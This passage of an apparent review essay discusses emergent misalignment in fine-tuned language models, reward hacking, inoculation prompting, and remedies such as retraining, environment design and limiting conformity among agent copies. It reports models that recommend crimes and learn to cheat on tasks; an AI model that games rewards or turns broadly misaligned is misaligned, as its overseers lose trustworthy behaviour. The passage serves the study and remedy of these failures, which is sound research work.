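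Other results don't fit well with the idea that harmful training gives a model a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models that behaved badly described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, which would be more like confusion than like taking on a bad character.

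The effect also varies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. Even training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum produced some broad misalignment in their study, though training on the most downvoted answers produced more. In Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, the educational version of the code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version, so the contrast that best supports the character reading doesn't always appear.

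Doris's distinction between robust and local traits is useful here. If a model gives misaligned answers to 6 percent of a broad set of questions, its new disposition is a poor predictor of any single answer. But over 50 such questions, it has about a 95 percent chance of giving at least one misaligned answer, if the answers are independent. Hartshorne and May found much the same pattern in schoolchildren.

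On balance, this is closer to a change in character than to a misplaced rule. Something general changes, and it affects conduct in situations that share no obvious trigger with the training. Gigerenzer's formula can accommodate this because it has always included the mind, but his toolbox doesn't explain it. Leibo and colleagues' theory does better. If an agent acts by asking what an agent like itself would do, then training that changes its view of what it is like should change its behavior almost everywhere.

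### Four kinds of remedy

| Remedy | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule | Retrain a model that has learned to cheat | Several, on single models, with some success |
| Teach agents to switch rules | Have an agent check who set a default | Partial, through changes to prompts |
| Design the environment | Make partners' past conduct visible | In simulated groups, with effects that depend on the model |
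| Limit where a rule is used | Let agents follow a majority only if its members judge independently | None of the studies described here |

Of the remedies available to developers, changing what a model has learned has the best evidence. According to the OpenAI paper, a small amount of further training on harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment, even if the examples have nothing to do with alignment. Another method, inoculation prompting, works during the original training. While a model was learning to cheat on a task, Jose and Stastny told it that cheating was acceptable in that task. It still learned to cheat, but was otherwise about as aligned as models that had never learned to. They note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in a replication with other models, so developers can't rely on inoculation prompting yet.

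The wording has to be present while the model is learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model's answers became favorable to reward hacking and stayed so when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. A model's statements about a rule are evidently a poor guide to how further training will affect the model.

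These repairs all deal with broad misalignment. They don't show that developers can retrain an agent to be more careful about defaults or majorities, and attempts to reduce conformity by prompting had mixed results.

Teaching agents to switch rules is more ambitious. An agent would need to notice who set a default, how likely it is to meet a partner again, and whether its peers judged independently. Getting an agent to look for such facts is harder than getting it to act on them. Telling GPT-4 that its partner sometimes made mistakes was enough to make it forgive, so some switching is possible when an agent has the relevant fact.

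*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a theory of how an agent should divide that effort. It distinguishes breadth, roughly how many parties and relationships the agent keeps track of, from depth, how many steps ahead it looks. An agent with limited resources has to trade one off against the other. In a simple version of the model, an agent with breadth b and depth H uses b + bH units of resources. With 60 units, it can look five steps ahead if its breadth is 10, but only two if its breadth is 20.

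Their example is a moderator that must decide whether to sanction only two extremists or also the person who connects them to everyone else. Sanctioning all three looks better over two steps because it immediately slows the spread of extreme views, but worse over ten because resentment spreads through the connector's contacts. A moderator that treats the three as one group can't choose the better option, however far ahead it looks.

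Kanwal and colleagues suggest that many alignment failures may come from mismatches between moral computation and context rather than from wrong objectives. Their example makes this believable for shortsighted moderators, but they haven't tested it on AI systems. The explanation fits emergent misalignment poorly, since a model that recommends crimes doesn't seem to be short of computing time. The theory also measures every strategy by its distance from an ideal agent that knows all the consequences, a standard to which Gigerenzer would object. Deciding how to divide the effort also takes effort, which is the regress Rieskamp described.

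One advantage of changing an agent's environment is that it requires no access to the model. Pilgrim and colleagues greatly changed their agents' conduct by changing a payment. Their second market also shows the risk of leaving something important without a price. If it had charged 500 for a mistake as well as 1 per token, an accurate agent would have paid about 473 a round and a quick, careless one about 610. Accuracy would then have been cheaper, but the market would have had to pay more than 473 per answer for any agent to make a profit.

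The same institution can help groups of one model and harm groups of another. Vallinder and Hughes let donors punish a recipient by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Groups of Claude agents punished in 0.06 percent of encounters and became somewhat richer, while groups of Gemini agents punished in 14 percent and became much poorer. A designer would therefore have to test an institution again whenever the agents in it change.

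The remaining option is to use a rule only where it is known to work. Gigerenzer gives a general reason for this when he claims that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined worlds with plenty of data. The same reasoning explains the success of 1/N, because a method that estimates a great deal from the past will perform worse when the future differs.

Newer results make that claim hard to accept as it stands. Language models are among the most complex algorithms, yet they handle many situations that nobody defined in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated far less when matches became short, and the models of 2026 gave less weight to a majority whose answer made little sense. One explanation is that the text an agent learned from covers situations the agent itself has not faced, since people have written a great deal about short relationships, dishonest sellers and foolish crowds.

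People have written much less about working alongside hundreds of copies of oneself. Data on this are scarce and the world is changing quickly, so Gigerenzer's claim still mostly holds. An operator could reasonably forbid agents from treating agreement among copies as evidence until someone measures how often the copies make the same mistakes.
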